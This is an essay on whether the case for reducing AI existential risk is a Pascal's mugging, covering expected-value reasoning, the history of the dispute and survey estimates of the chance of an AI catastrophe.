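# Whether arguments for reducing AI risk amount to a Pascal's mugging

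## Pascal's wager, Pascal's mugging and the argument for reducing AI risk

In a Pascal's mugging, accepting a bad-looking offer has a higher expected value than refusing it because the promised payoff is finite but enormous, even though the promise is almost certainly empty. The name comes from a 2007 thought experiment in which a stranger demands money and backs the demand with an absurdly large threat. Critics of work on AI safety have borrowed the term, arguing that the case for reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe also multiplies a tiny probability by stakes so large that the product outweighs every ordinary consideration. Defenders often reply that the probabilities are far from tiny. Much of the dispute arises because the two sides do not always have the same probability in mind.

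### Expected value and Pascal's wager

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. *Pascal's Wager*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates this with a bet on a fair coin. Playing costs a dollar, heads pays three dollars and tails pays nothing. The player is equally likely to gain two dollars or lose one, so the expected value of playing is (2 × 1/2) + (−1 × 1/2), or fifty cents. Declining is worth zero, so standard decision theory, which recommends the option with the highest expected value, recommends playing. Few people would disagree in this case, and someone who took the bet all day would almost surely make money.

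Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician, applied the same reasoning to belief in God. He did not try to prove that God exists. He argued that believing, or taking steps towards belief, is the better bet. In the modern reconstruction the payoffs look like this, where f₁, f₂ and f₃ stand for any finite values:

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | infinite | f₁ |
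| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ |

Let p be the probability that God exists, and let f₁ be the finite payoff of wagering for God if God does not exist. The expected value of wagering for God is (∞ × p) + f₁(1 − p), which is infinite for every p above zero. The expected value of wagering against is finite. Wagering for God therefore has the higher expected value whether a doubter puts p at one in two or one in a trillion trillion.

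The argument depends entirely on the infinite reward, which also causes many of its problems. Some philosophers doubt that infinite value makes sense, and others point out that rival gods could offer the same reward. The calculation also gives very different actions the same expected value. Suppose someone tosses a coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is still infinity, so this plan scores as high as wagering for God outright. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that even ignoring Pascal and going out for a hamburger has infinite expected value, because a person who does so still has some chance of ending up a believer. If every action has infinite expected value, the calculation cannot rank them.

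Pascal's mugging was designed to test the natural conclusion that infinite values cause the problem with Pascal's wager, and that expected value reasoning is safe as long as the numbers are finite.

### The mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI, posed the finite version of Pascal's wager in a blog post, *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and says that otherwise he will use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people.

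The four arrows in the stranger's number are a notation that the computer scientist Donald Knuth devised for very large numbers. One arrow means ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 3 × 3 × 3, or 27. Two arrows mean repeated exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. With three arrows, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of more than 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below. A tower of only four threes has about 3.6 trillion digits when written out.

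Yudkowsky argues that the low probability of so wild a threat need not offset its size, because a payoff can grow much faster than its probability shrinks. His argument uses Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor for assigning probabilities to claims before testing them. The probability of a hypothesis depends on the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and each extra binary digit halves that probability. Magic powers from outside the universe take a long program to describe. If they take a thousand digits more than an ordinary alternative, their probability is lower by a factor of about 10³⁰¹. But the size of the threat adds very little to the program, since "3↑↑↑↑3" is only six symbols. Adding another arrow lengthens the program by only a few digits, and it increases the number of victims by far more than the resulting drop in probability can offset.

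Yudkowsky was worried about machines. A person would laugh at the stranger and keep the five dollars, but an AI that applied the rule literally would have no instinct to refuse, and slight imbalances among tiny probabilities could determine everything it did.

Two years later, in *Pascal's mugging*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) turned the problem into a dialogue with Pascal as the victim. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers to pay Pascal double the wallet's value tomorrow if Pascal hands it over now. Pascal refuses. The mugger raises the offer to ten times the value and asks how likely he is to keep his word. Pascal says perhaps one in a thousand. The mugger then offers two thousand times the value and says the bet now favours Pascal. Pascal refuses again, for a good reason. The wallet holds 10 livres, and while there may be a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting 100 livres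 tomorrow, the chance of getting 20,000 is much lower because the mugger probably doesn't have that much money.

So the mugger stops offering money and claims to be a magician from the "Seventh Dimension" who can grant any finite quantity of happiness. In the dialogue, Pascal values happy days without limit, considers two thousand of them exactly twice as good as one thousand, and is not averse to risk. He thinks there is a one in a quadrillion chance that the mugger has these powers. The mugger then asks how likely it is that he has the powers and will also use them to keep any promise he makes tonight, however extravagant. Pascal says the chance is one in ten quadrillion.

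The rest is multiplication. The 10 livres are worth one happy day to Pascal. A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would make the deal exactly fair, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion:

(1 / 10 quadrillion) × 1,000 quadrillion days − 1 day = 99 days

Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics. He asks whether he has become confused about infinity, but the mugger assures him that his own powers are "strictly finite", and Pascal hands over the wallet.

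The mugger gets past Pascal's earlier, sensible refusal by changing the order of his questions. Pascal lowered the probability as the promised sum of money rose. But when the offer involves magic, he commits to one probability for every possible promise before he hears the size of this one, so the mugger only has to name a payoff big enough to outweigh the low probability. Some philosophers think Pascal should have kept lowering his estimate as the offer grew, though how steeply it should fall is disputed.

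### A puzzle about expected value

Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of "rationality" than give the mugger five dollars, and he left the problem for philosophers to solve. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, reads Bostrom's dialogue as a reductio ad absurdum of the principle that one should always take the option with the highest expected value. On this reading, the dialogue discredits the principle by drawing an absurd conclusion from it, that one should pay the mugger. The conclusion also depends on assuming that value has no upper limit and that the mugger's claim deserves some fixed probability above zero. Each assumption looks reasonable on its own, but anyone who refuses to pay has to give up one of them or say what is wrong with the principle.

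Fanaticism is the view that any guaranteed good is worse than a tiny chance of a large enough good, no matter how tiny the chance. In Wilkinson's formal version, for every probability ε above zero and every finite value v, there is a finite value V large enough that getting V with probability ε, and nothing otherwise, is better than getting v for certain.

Anyone who maximises expected value and sets no upper limit on value is committed to this, because any V greater than v/ε is large enough. The commitment arises even without muggers or magic, as the philosopher Petra Kosonen shows with a series of charities in *Tiny probabilities of great value*. Charity A saves one life for certain. Charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people, or ten lives in expectation, and plenty of people would choose it over A. Charity C has a 0.1% chance of saving 10,000, again ten in expectation. Much later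 in the series, Charity Z has a probability of 10⁻²⁶ of saving 10²⁷ lives. That is still ten in expectation, but anyone who gives to Z instead of A lets one person die for a chance that is, in practice, zero. Most people want to stop favouring the larger but less likely payoff somewhere between B and Z, but it is hard to say where, since no single step looks much worse than the one before.

People call reasoning near the Z end "Pascalian" because it rests on a probability so small that letting it decide the matter seems unreasonable. There is no agreed threshold for how small the probability must be.

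Wilkinson's own example is closer to real philanthropy. A donor can spend $2,000 on bednets, which will certainly prevent one death from malaria, or on speculative research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a minute chance of allowing blissful lives to continue without end in the distant future. Even if that chance were one in 10¹⁰⁰, the research would have the higher expected value. Funding AI safety also means spending money now in the hope of protecting, among others, people who may live much later. Those who raise the Pascal's mugging objection liken it to the positronium research, while defenders consider it much closer to Charity B.

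### The argument for reducing AI risk

In its simplest form the argument runs as follows. Advanced AI might cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Effort now, such as technical research or regulation, might make that less likely. The loss would be immense, since it would take in everyone then alive and, on many moral views, everyone who would otherwise have lived later. So the effort is worth a great deal, even if it will probably turn out to have changed nothing. As a formula:

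**value of an effort = (chance of making the difference) × (value lost in catastrophe)**

The chance of making the difference is the probability that the effort averts a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. In an interview, *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen gives a picture that explains why this is the right probability to use. If the catastrophe will happen whatever one does, or will not happen whatever one does, the effort gains nothing. The effort gains something only if one's action decides whether the catastrophe happens, and the gain is then everything the catastrophe would have destroyed. A full account would also subtract the cost of the effort and allow for the chance that it backfires.

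The first factor equals the baseline risk (the probability of catastrophe if nobody makes the effort) multiplied by the share of those catastrophes that the effort would avert. As a hypothetical example, if the baseline risk is 10% and a research programme would avert one in every 100,000 of the catastrophes that would otherwise occur, the programme has a one-in-a-million chance of averting a catastrophe. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, that chance is worth 8,000 lives in expectation.

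In Bostrom's version of the mugging, Pascal assigns a single probability, one in ten quadrillion, to everything that has to go right. The argument for reducing AI risk involves several probabilities, and a tiny one could enter in three places.

The tiny probability could be that of the catastrophe itself. If AI had only a one-in-a-trillion chance of destroying humanity, any argument for reducing that risk would be Pascalian. People rebut this version of the objection most often. The forum essay *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that people who work in AI safety, when asked for the chance of human extinction within ten years, gave figures such as 10%, 20% or 50%. The essay's own figure is far lower, perhaps 1%, but that is still an ordinary probability, about the share of Americans in prison at any given time. Its example of a truly Pascalian danger is human extinction caused by a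 malaria vaccine.

The next place the small number can appear is the chance that a given effort averts the catastrophe, which those figures don't measure. The invented programme above has only a one-in-a-million chance of mattering, even though the baseline risk it faces is one in ten. In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2026) argues that the chance of making a difference decides whether something is a mugging. On Thornley's account, citing a high "p(doom)", the informal name for the baseline risk, therefore doesn't answer the charge. Thornley still thinks the charge fails, because an individual's chance of helping to avert disaster is not that small.

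The last place a small probability can enter is the value lost in a catastrophe, which is less obvious because it looks like a plain quantity. Nobody knows how many people will live if humanity survives, so this value is itself an expected value, an average over possible futures weighted by their probabilities. A remote possibility can dominate that average. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that humanity spreads through space and 10²⁴ people eventually live, that possibility alone adds 10¹⁸ expected lives, more than a hundred million times the present population. A commenter on *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* says critics have this in mind when they apply the comparison to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority. These critics grant that extinction is a serious possibility, but they question the probability that septillions of people will live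 if humanity survives.

Kosonen treats the three as separate arguments: Low Risks, No Difference and Small Future. She rejects all of them as objections to longtermism, but she thinks No Difference is the strongest. The distinction is useful because each argument calls for different evidence. Low Risks depends on forecasts about AI, No Difference on how much one donor, researcher or programme can change the outcome, and Small Future on how long humanity might last and how many people might live. Small Future does not work against someone who counts only people alive today.

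A good answer to one objection can make another harder to answer. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad shows this with a model in which every century of human life has the same value and carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then (1 − r)/r times the value of one century. If the risk is 0.1% per century, the future is worth nearly a thousand centuries like this one, but if it is 20%, the future is worth only four. So unless the danger later passes, a defender who answers the Low Risks argument by insisting that the danger is high also lowers the expected value of the future that the effort is meant to save.

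## Who has made the charge, and against which argument

The best-known early protest against the comparison with Pascal is about living forever and cryonics, not AI. In *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy*, Yudkowsky (2009) describes a lunch at which he remarked that known physics does not let anyone live forever, but that it may be mistaken. If an infinite future is possible, he argued, losing it would be worse than all of one's finite mistakes combined. A companion asked whether that wasn't a form of Pascal's wager. Yudkowsky says the same reply comes up all the time about cryonics, the practice of freezing people who have died in the hope that later technology can revive them. When one person mentions the prospect of a thousand extra years of life, another says "Pascal's wager".

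Yudkowsky argues that Pascal's wager fails because its God is extremely improbable and equally improbable gods would punish the same belief, not because the payoff is large. He complains that people who hear of a large payoff and think of Pascal have not checked whether the new case has either problem. He sets out their reasoning roughly like this: cryonics has a large payoff, so the argument for it would hold even if the probability were tiny; therefore the probability is tiny; therefore it isn't worth thinking about. The middle step is a mistake, because the probability may be large even if the argument would hold with a tiny one.

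This also applies to the baseline risk from AI, which a critic has to estimate before calling it tiny. It applies less well to the chance of making the difference. In cryonics, that chance is nearly the same as the chance that the procedure works, because if it does, the person who paid for it gets the extra years because he paid. Someone who gives money to AI safety may be entirely right about the danger and still not change the outcome.

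### What early advocates calculated

Later in 2009, Anna Salamon, an advocate of AI safety work, did the sum in public in the closing talk at the Singularity Summit, a conference on technology and the future. She called the talk a back-of-the-envelope calculation, as the programme in MIRI's *Singularity Summit* shows. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an AI safety non-profit that co-produced the conference under its earlier name, the Singularity Institute. According to a live blog in The New Atlantis (2009), Salamon ended by urging people to fund AI research and the institute. The talk is therefore a good place to check whether advocates were raising money by multiplying tiny probabilities by vast stakes.

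Her probabilities were not tiny. *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity*, a post on the forum LessWrong that the talk inspired, repeats her four inputs:

- an 80% chance that someone eventually builds advanced AI, before humanity dies out in some other way
- an 80% chance that such an AI, without safeguards, kills everyone
- a 40% chance that people manage to develop safeguards
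- a 30% chance that the work then under way is what saves humanity

Multiplying them gives 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3, or just under 8%, which the post reports as 7%. This is the chance that current work saves the world. The New Atlantis blogger also heard "7 percent" but guessed that it meant the chance of the world ending. That reading can't be right, because the first two inputs alone put the chance of catastrophe without safeguards at 64%.

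Salamon applied this to the roughly seven billion people then alive and divided the result among possible contributors. A commenter under a fundraising appeal by the Singularity Institute (2011) quotes the transcript: "Per $100 of funding, also something like 800 lives." That is eight lives per dollar, without counting future generations. If the 800 lives are a share of the seven billion, then $100 buys about a one-in-nine-million chance of averting the catastrophe. So the same calculation gives a 7% chance for the whole effort and a very small one for an individual donor.

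The result is also hard to believe because all four inputs are guesses. Another LessWrong post, *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, shows how easily such guesses produce huge returns. It assumes that AI currently poses a 10% risk, that a hundred good papers would persuade the 30% of researchers who don't take safety seriously but could, and that each paper costs $100,000. A dollar then reduces the risk by 0.1 × 0.3 / (100 × 100,000), or three in a billion. The post puts this at a little over two present lives per dollar, but for seven billion people the figure should be about 21. Even the lower figure made its author suspicious of the model.

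Salamon herself told her audience not to trust the calculation too much, but she said that the bargain seemed robust and that assuming a slower transition to powerful AI would lower the estimate by perhaps a factor of ten. She later withdrew the claim of robustness and said that her estimate of what a donation achieves had fallen but was still high. By then the charity evaluator GiveWell had published a general critique of ranking charities by such rough formulas.

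Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, recalled that some other supporters of the institute relied mainly on the argument that its goal was so important that even an infinitesimal chance of success would make it the best charity. For a time he thought Pascal's mugging was his main disagreement with most of them. But in an online exchange with the novelist Greg Egan, Yudkowsky put the odds of badly made AI wiping out humanity at easily more than 10%. If someone could show that the odds were below 1%, he wrote, AI would probably be the wrong use of extra resources, because other neglected dangers would matter more.

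### The dispute of 2015

Dylan Matthews, a journalist, brought the charge to a wide readership after attending a conference of effective altruists at Google's offices in California in the summer of 2015. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and careful reasoning to do as much good as possible. In Vox's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), Matthews wrote that the movement had begun with global poverty but was turning to research on preventing an AI apocalypse. Several people at the conference told him that poverty was a "rounding error" by comparison. He suspected that computer scientists had persuaded each other that the best way to save the world was to do computer science.

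People at the conference told Matthews that even a tiny chance of reducing AI risk would outweigh poverty relief, because 10⁵² people might live in the future. In his Pascal passage, which Ball (2021) reproduces in *My expected value is bigger than yours*, Matthews replied that this logic could justify almost anything, including doing what a wizard asks.

Matthews also did not believe that anyone understood AI well enough to estimate probabilities as precisely as the argument requires, in lines quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015). If a donation reduces the probability of doom by 10⁻¹⁷ and 10⁵² lives are at stake, it saves 10³⁵ lives in expectation and is an excellent use of money. With a reduction of only 10⁻⁶⁵, the same donation saves 10⁻¹³ of a life and is a waste of money. He thought nobody could tell which case was the real one.

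This objection is strong against the people he had been talking to. They had said that the probability could be as small as one liked, which left them no way to show that it was 10⁻¹⁷ and not 10⁻⁶⁵. The objection is weaker against a calculation like Salamon's. Her estimate of eight lives per dollar could be thousands of times too high and a donation would still look good by ordinary standards. It would have to be 16,000 times too high before a life cost $2,000, the price of preventing a malaria death in Wilkinson's bednet example. Four guesses multiplied together could be wrong by that much, but a critic would have to show that by arguing about the particular guesses.

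Several defenders replied that Matthews had criticized an argument they didn't need. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander grants on his blog, Slate Star Codex, that the mugging argument is shaky. *A response to Matthews on AI risk* divides his case into three complaints, of which only the third concerns the size of a probability: that work on AI risk is self-serving, that it is self-defeating, and that it rests on Pascal's mugging.

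The same year, another defender used the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's discussion site, to ask people to stop dismissing AI safety research as a Pascal's mugging. Most of those who do the research, the post argued, don't think their chances are infinitesimal. It gives an example of what one of them might believe:

- There is a 10% chance that humanity creates a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, within a century.
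- There is a 30% chance that harder and earlier work can solve the problem of making it safe.
- Five suitable people who start now and work on it for their whole careers would raise the odds of a solution by a hundredth of that 30%, or 0.3 percentage points.

The team therefore has a 0.03% chance of making the difference, and each member's share is 0.006%, or about one in 17,000. To check the last input, the author notes that five people would have increased the total effort at the time by a fifth. The calculation includes no enormous payoff. The author compares the odds to those of an extra researcher looking for a cure for malaria. The author also accepts that critics might find the inputs far too optimistic, or think that the work could do harm or should wait, and wanted them to make those arguments.

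Some commenters replied that the comparison did fit some arguments. One said it might not answer the case for the whole field, but it did answer arguments in the style of Nick Bostrom, which were most of what he heard from advocates in person. Another quoted a recent New Yorker profile in which Bostrom reasons that if a future with trillions of digital minds has even a 1% chance of coming about, cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one per cent would be worth more than billions of present lives. This commenter said talk of Pascal's mugging would not go away while the field's most prominent academic argued like this. The post's author answered that critics should address the best argument for the work before dismissing the work. A third commenter thought Bostrom's argument was the best in one sense, because it had the most far-reaching implications, even if it was not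 the most robust.

The author also conceded that when someone insists the work will almost certainly fail, defenders can fall back on saying that the future is so large that the work is worth trying anyway. The author advised against this and wanted defenders to argue that the problem is solvable. This fallback helps explain why the dispute has lasted. A defender who starts with ordinary odds but appeals to the size of the future when pressed has changed arguments, and the charge can be fair to the second argument even if it is unfair to the first.

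Issawiki's *Pascal's mugging and AI safety* summarises what became the standard reply, which is that people call 1% a very small probability, but the probability in a mugging is more like 1/3↑↑↑3. Expected value works perfectly well at 1%. The reply is sound, but only a large collective effort could have a 1% chance of success. Even on fairly hopeful assumptions, the researcher imagined in the Forum post had one chance in 17,000.

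### Critics since 2020

In *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*, published in the magazine Philosophy Now in 2020, the philosopher Derek Leben uses Pascal differently, to ask whether anyone should build advanced AI at all. He starts from a lawsuit that tried to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator in Europe, because it might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Physicists thought this extremely unlikely, though none called it impossible. Leben's rule is to ignore catastrophes below some threshold of plausibility and to treat any catastrophe above it as an infinite loss, which outweighs every finite benefit. The black hole may fall below the threshold, but Leben thinks that AI destroying humanity is above it, so the rule seems to forbid building AI.

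But Leben also finds it plausible that humanity might die out because it *didn't* build AI, if some other threat arrives that only a superintelligence could deal with. He says the two infinite losses cancel, leaving only finite benefits, such as an end to poverty and disease, which favour building AI.

Leben's threshold excludes tiny probabilities, so he is not accusing anyone of relying on one. His difficulties come from treating extinction as an infinite loss. Suppose that extinction is 10% likely if people build AI and 1% likely if they don't. On Leben's method the two dangers still cancel, although one is ten times as likely as the other. If extinction is instead a very large finite loss, they don't cancel, and the outcome depends on the probabilities.

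More recent public critics often make other complaints. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the three objections they consider most popular. The Distraction Argument is that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as misinformation and biased decisions. The other two concern human frailty and the checkpoints at which people could intervene. Pascal's mugging is not among the three, though Swoboda and colleagues say their list is incomplete. Their closest example is a 2024 remark by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who called the claim that AI could escape control and destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative" and said that it takes attention away from more important things. Her complaint about attention could be right even if the probability of such a catastrophe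 were substantial.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares state their thesis in the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which gives critics little reason to talk about tiny probabilities. A critic who rejects the thesis has to say why the authors' confidence is misplaced. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) brings up failed predictions of disaster, from Malthus on overpopulation to the Y2K computer bug, and adds that Yudkowsky himself once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity by 2010. The reviewer also allows that a serial doom-monger can still be right. The failed predictions are a reason to trust the book's forecast less, but they don't show that its argument would work for any probability above zero.

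Some recent arguments for action also avoid both tiny probabilities and astronomical numbers. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones starts from the roughly $10 million at which American policymakers value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per head. Spread over two decades, that amount could justify spending about 5% of GDP a year. Jones estimates that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3%. His calculation counts only people already alive. The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, so how much to spend still depends on how much the spending would reduce it.

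In 2026 Thornley shifted attention from the odds of catastrophe to one person's chance of helping to avert it.

### Four versions of the charge

Critics who mention Pascal, or who are answered as if they had, may be making any of four complaints.

One complaint is that catastrophe is too unlikely. Mitchell comes closest to making it, although "very unlikely" could mean one in a hundred or one in a billion, and only the second would make the case Pascalian. The philosopher David Thorstad also argues that people overestimate existential risk, which is one of the topics of *David Thorstad*, an episode of the podcast Bio(un)ethical. But someone can think that others overestimate a risk and still think it is large enough to act on. Yudkowsky offered to drop the subject if the odds were below 1%, so against someone like him this complaint is an ordinary disagreement about forecasts.

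Another complaint is that no individual's effort is likely enough to matter. It applies to both the $100 donor in Salamon's talk and the Forum author's researcher. People who state this complaint are easier to find than people who hold it. Kosonen and Thornley both set it out carefully and then reject it. It has much less force against Jones, who considers what a whole country should spend.

Matthews held that the probabilities are invented, and the computer scientist Nick Szabo made a related complaint about what he called "Pascal's scams". In Bostrom's original puzzle, Pascal trusts his own estimate and gets into trouble when he multiplies the payoff by it, whereas Matthews doubted that there was any estimate worth multiplying. His doubt also applies to larger probabilities, since Salamon's 30% chance that current work saves humanity was as much a guess as any figure with sixteen zeros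 in it.

Matthews also objected that the argument depends entirely on the size of the stakes. A simple test is to count only people alive today and see whether the argument still supports the same conclusion. Salamon's calculation passes, given her probabilities, and so does Jones's. The argument Matthews heard at the conference fails, because cutting the odds of extinction by 10⁻¹⁷ saves less than a ten-millionth of one life among the eight billion people alive today.

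## How likely an AI catastrophe is, on believers' and sceptics' estimates

Judging whether an AI catastrophe is too unlikely to bother with requires some idea of how small a probability must be before acting on it becomes unreasonable. Most people have little feel for this. One in ten thousand and one in ten trillion both sound like "almost never", although the first is a billion times larger.

### A scale of smallness

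One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that worries about Pascal's mugging are out of place at probabilities of one in a million or higher, because people routinely take precautions against risks between one in a thousand and one in a million, and others consider this prudent. The writer's main example is aviation. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, so the chance of a failure on a typical flight is between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. Airlines still use planes that can fly on the remaining engine, and pilots practise for the failure in simulators and plan for it before each take-off. Fatal crashes from this cause happen on fewer than one in a million flights. Astronomers also search for dangerous asteroids, although an impact is even less likely.

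The writer calls this threshold conservative and leaves open what to do about risks below it. Whether a risk falls below it also depends on how the risk is divided up. The writer roughly estimates that a British pedestrian who crosses the road once without looking has about an eight in a million chance of injury. Someone who did this every day for seventy years would have nearly a one in five chance. If the roads were ten times safer, someone who ignored any risk below one in a million could ignore each careless crossing, and so the whole habit, although seventy years of it would still carry about a 2% chance of injury.

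Pascal's muggings involve far smaller probabilities than these estimates. In Bostrom's dialogue, the probability that the mugger will keep his promise is one in 10¹⁶, and in Yudkowsky's version even one in 10¹⁰⁰ would be enough for expected-value reasoning to favour paying.

| Probability | Example |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | a person has coeliac disease |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | an engine fails on a typical airline flight |
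| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million | a planet-killing asteroid hits the Earth in a given century |
| 1 in 10 billion | low enough to count as Pascalian, in the forum writer's view |
| 1 in 10¹⁶ | Bostrom's mugger keeps his promise |
| 1 in 10¹⁸ and below | a mugger can keep raising the offer to make up for odds like these |

### Recent forecasts

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, contains the newest large set of forecasts, collected between 19 May and 10 June 2026 from a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records of predicting world events). The organisers asked how likely it was that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. They also asked for separate answers assuming that AI progress up to 2030 is slow, leaving AI as a capable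 assistant, or rapid, producing AI that can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

In September the institute added forecasts by AI models, which it describes in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). Its dashboard, the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), reports the median of four leading models' answers to similar questions.

| Median probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
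|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, with no assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models (AIRO) | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The smallest figure in the table, 0.08% (one in 1,250), is 800 times the forum writer's threshold, even though it covers less than five years and assumes slow AI progress. However, the table doesn't quite measure existential catastrophe. Humanity could recover from losing a tenth of its people, so the probability of extinction must be lower. The table also leaves out existential catastrophes in which an AI takes permanent control of the world without killing that many people.

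The economist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, gives a slightly lower AIRO figure for 2050, under 5%. The models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5% at launch. The Forecasting Research Institute defends the exercise by noting that an AI model matched superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark in July 2026. Scott Alexander accepts that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but adds in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that researchers don't yet know how far this success extends to other kinds of question. The models did well on questions very different from whether an unprecedented catastrophe will happen decades from now.

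People who work on AI safety usually give higher figures. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists estimates of 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, and as high as 20% from Elon Musk. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. In a February 2026 survey answered by 59 people at a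 summit for leaders in AI safety, the median estimate for extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and no one gave a figure below 5%.

That last group is heavily self-selected, since people who think the risk is negligible rarely make a career of reducing it. The figures also answer different questions, which are easy to confuse. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". The Forecasting Research Institute cites this in the introduction to its dashboard as a 25% chance of human extinction, although things could go that badly and still leave many survivors.

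### What AI researchers in general think

The views of AI researchers in general are a better check on safety specialists' estimates, but recent surveys of these researchers have mostly covered topics other than the probability of extinction. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey want to slow or stop development of the most advanced AI. That suggests serious worry, but not necessarily about extinction, since a researcher could want a slowdown because of unemployment or cyberattacks.

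Another survey points the other way. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, concludes that existential threat is not most researchers' greatest worry. This is good evidence that the safety specialists don't speak for the whole profession. It is weaker evidence about how likely researchers think a catastrophe is, because the question was about their greatest worry. A researcher who thinks that AI is already spreading misinformation and has a 5% chance of ending civilisation could still name misinformation.

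A third study, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, does give probabilities. In it, 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. But the threshold for "catastrophic" is low. According to *New paper*, a forum post announcing the study, an outcome qualifies if it causes more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, so a very expensive software failure could count even if nobody died.

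The most recent direct answer about extinction comes from 2023, when the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. According to its *FAQ*, everyone who completed the survey answered two questions about outcomes similar to extinction, drawn from four versions. The median was 5% on three versions and 10% on the other. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports critics' complaint that speculation about extinction draws attention away from harms AI does now, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. People who answer a survey about the future of AI may also be more worried than those who ignore it. But such biases would have to be enormous to turn a Pascalian probability into a median of 5%, since even a median a hundred times lower would be one in 2,000.

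### The lowest estimates

Believers in AI risk can hardly settle whether the risk is Pascalian by quoting each other. The sceptics' estimates are a harder test.

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought together superforecasters and experts on particular dangers. The superforecasters were much less worried than the experts. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* gives their median for human extinction caused by AI by 2030 as 0.0001%, or one in a million. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, they gave 0.01% by 2030 and 2.13% by 2100, the latter about half their figure for nuclear weapons. Their estimate of extinction by 2100 more than quadrupled when they assumed that AI as capable as people would arrive by 2070.

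Individual answers varied far more than the medians suggest. One reader pooled the experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 and, leaving out seven people who answered exactly zero, found a fifth percentile of just under one in a million and a 95th of 37%. Some answers deserve little weight, since one participant remembered forecasters who thought an event more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible.

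The following year the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller and more careful study. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks working with 11 people who were worried about AI. They read background material, argued online and by video, and looked for events that could happen before 2030 and would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project. By the end, the sceptics' estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's had fallen from 25% to 20%.

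Two months of argument barely changed the sceptics' estimates. But their median of 0.12% is about one in 830, and many of them found their own forecasts worryingly high. If the catastrophe killed everyone alive today, a 0.12% chance of it would mean 9.6 million expected deaths.

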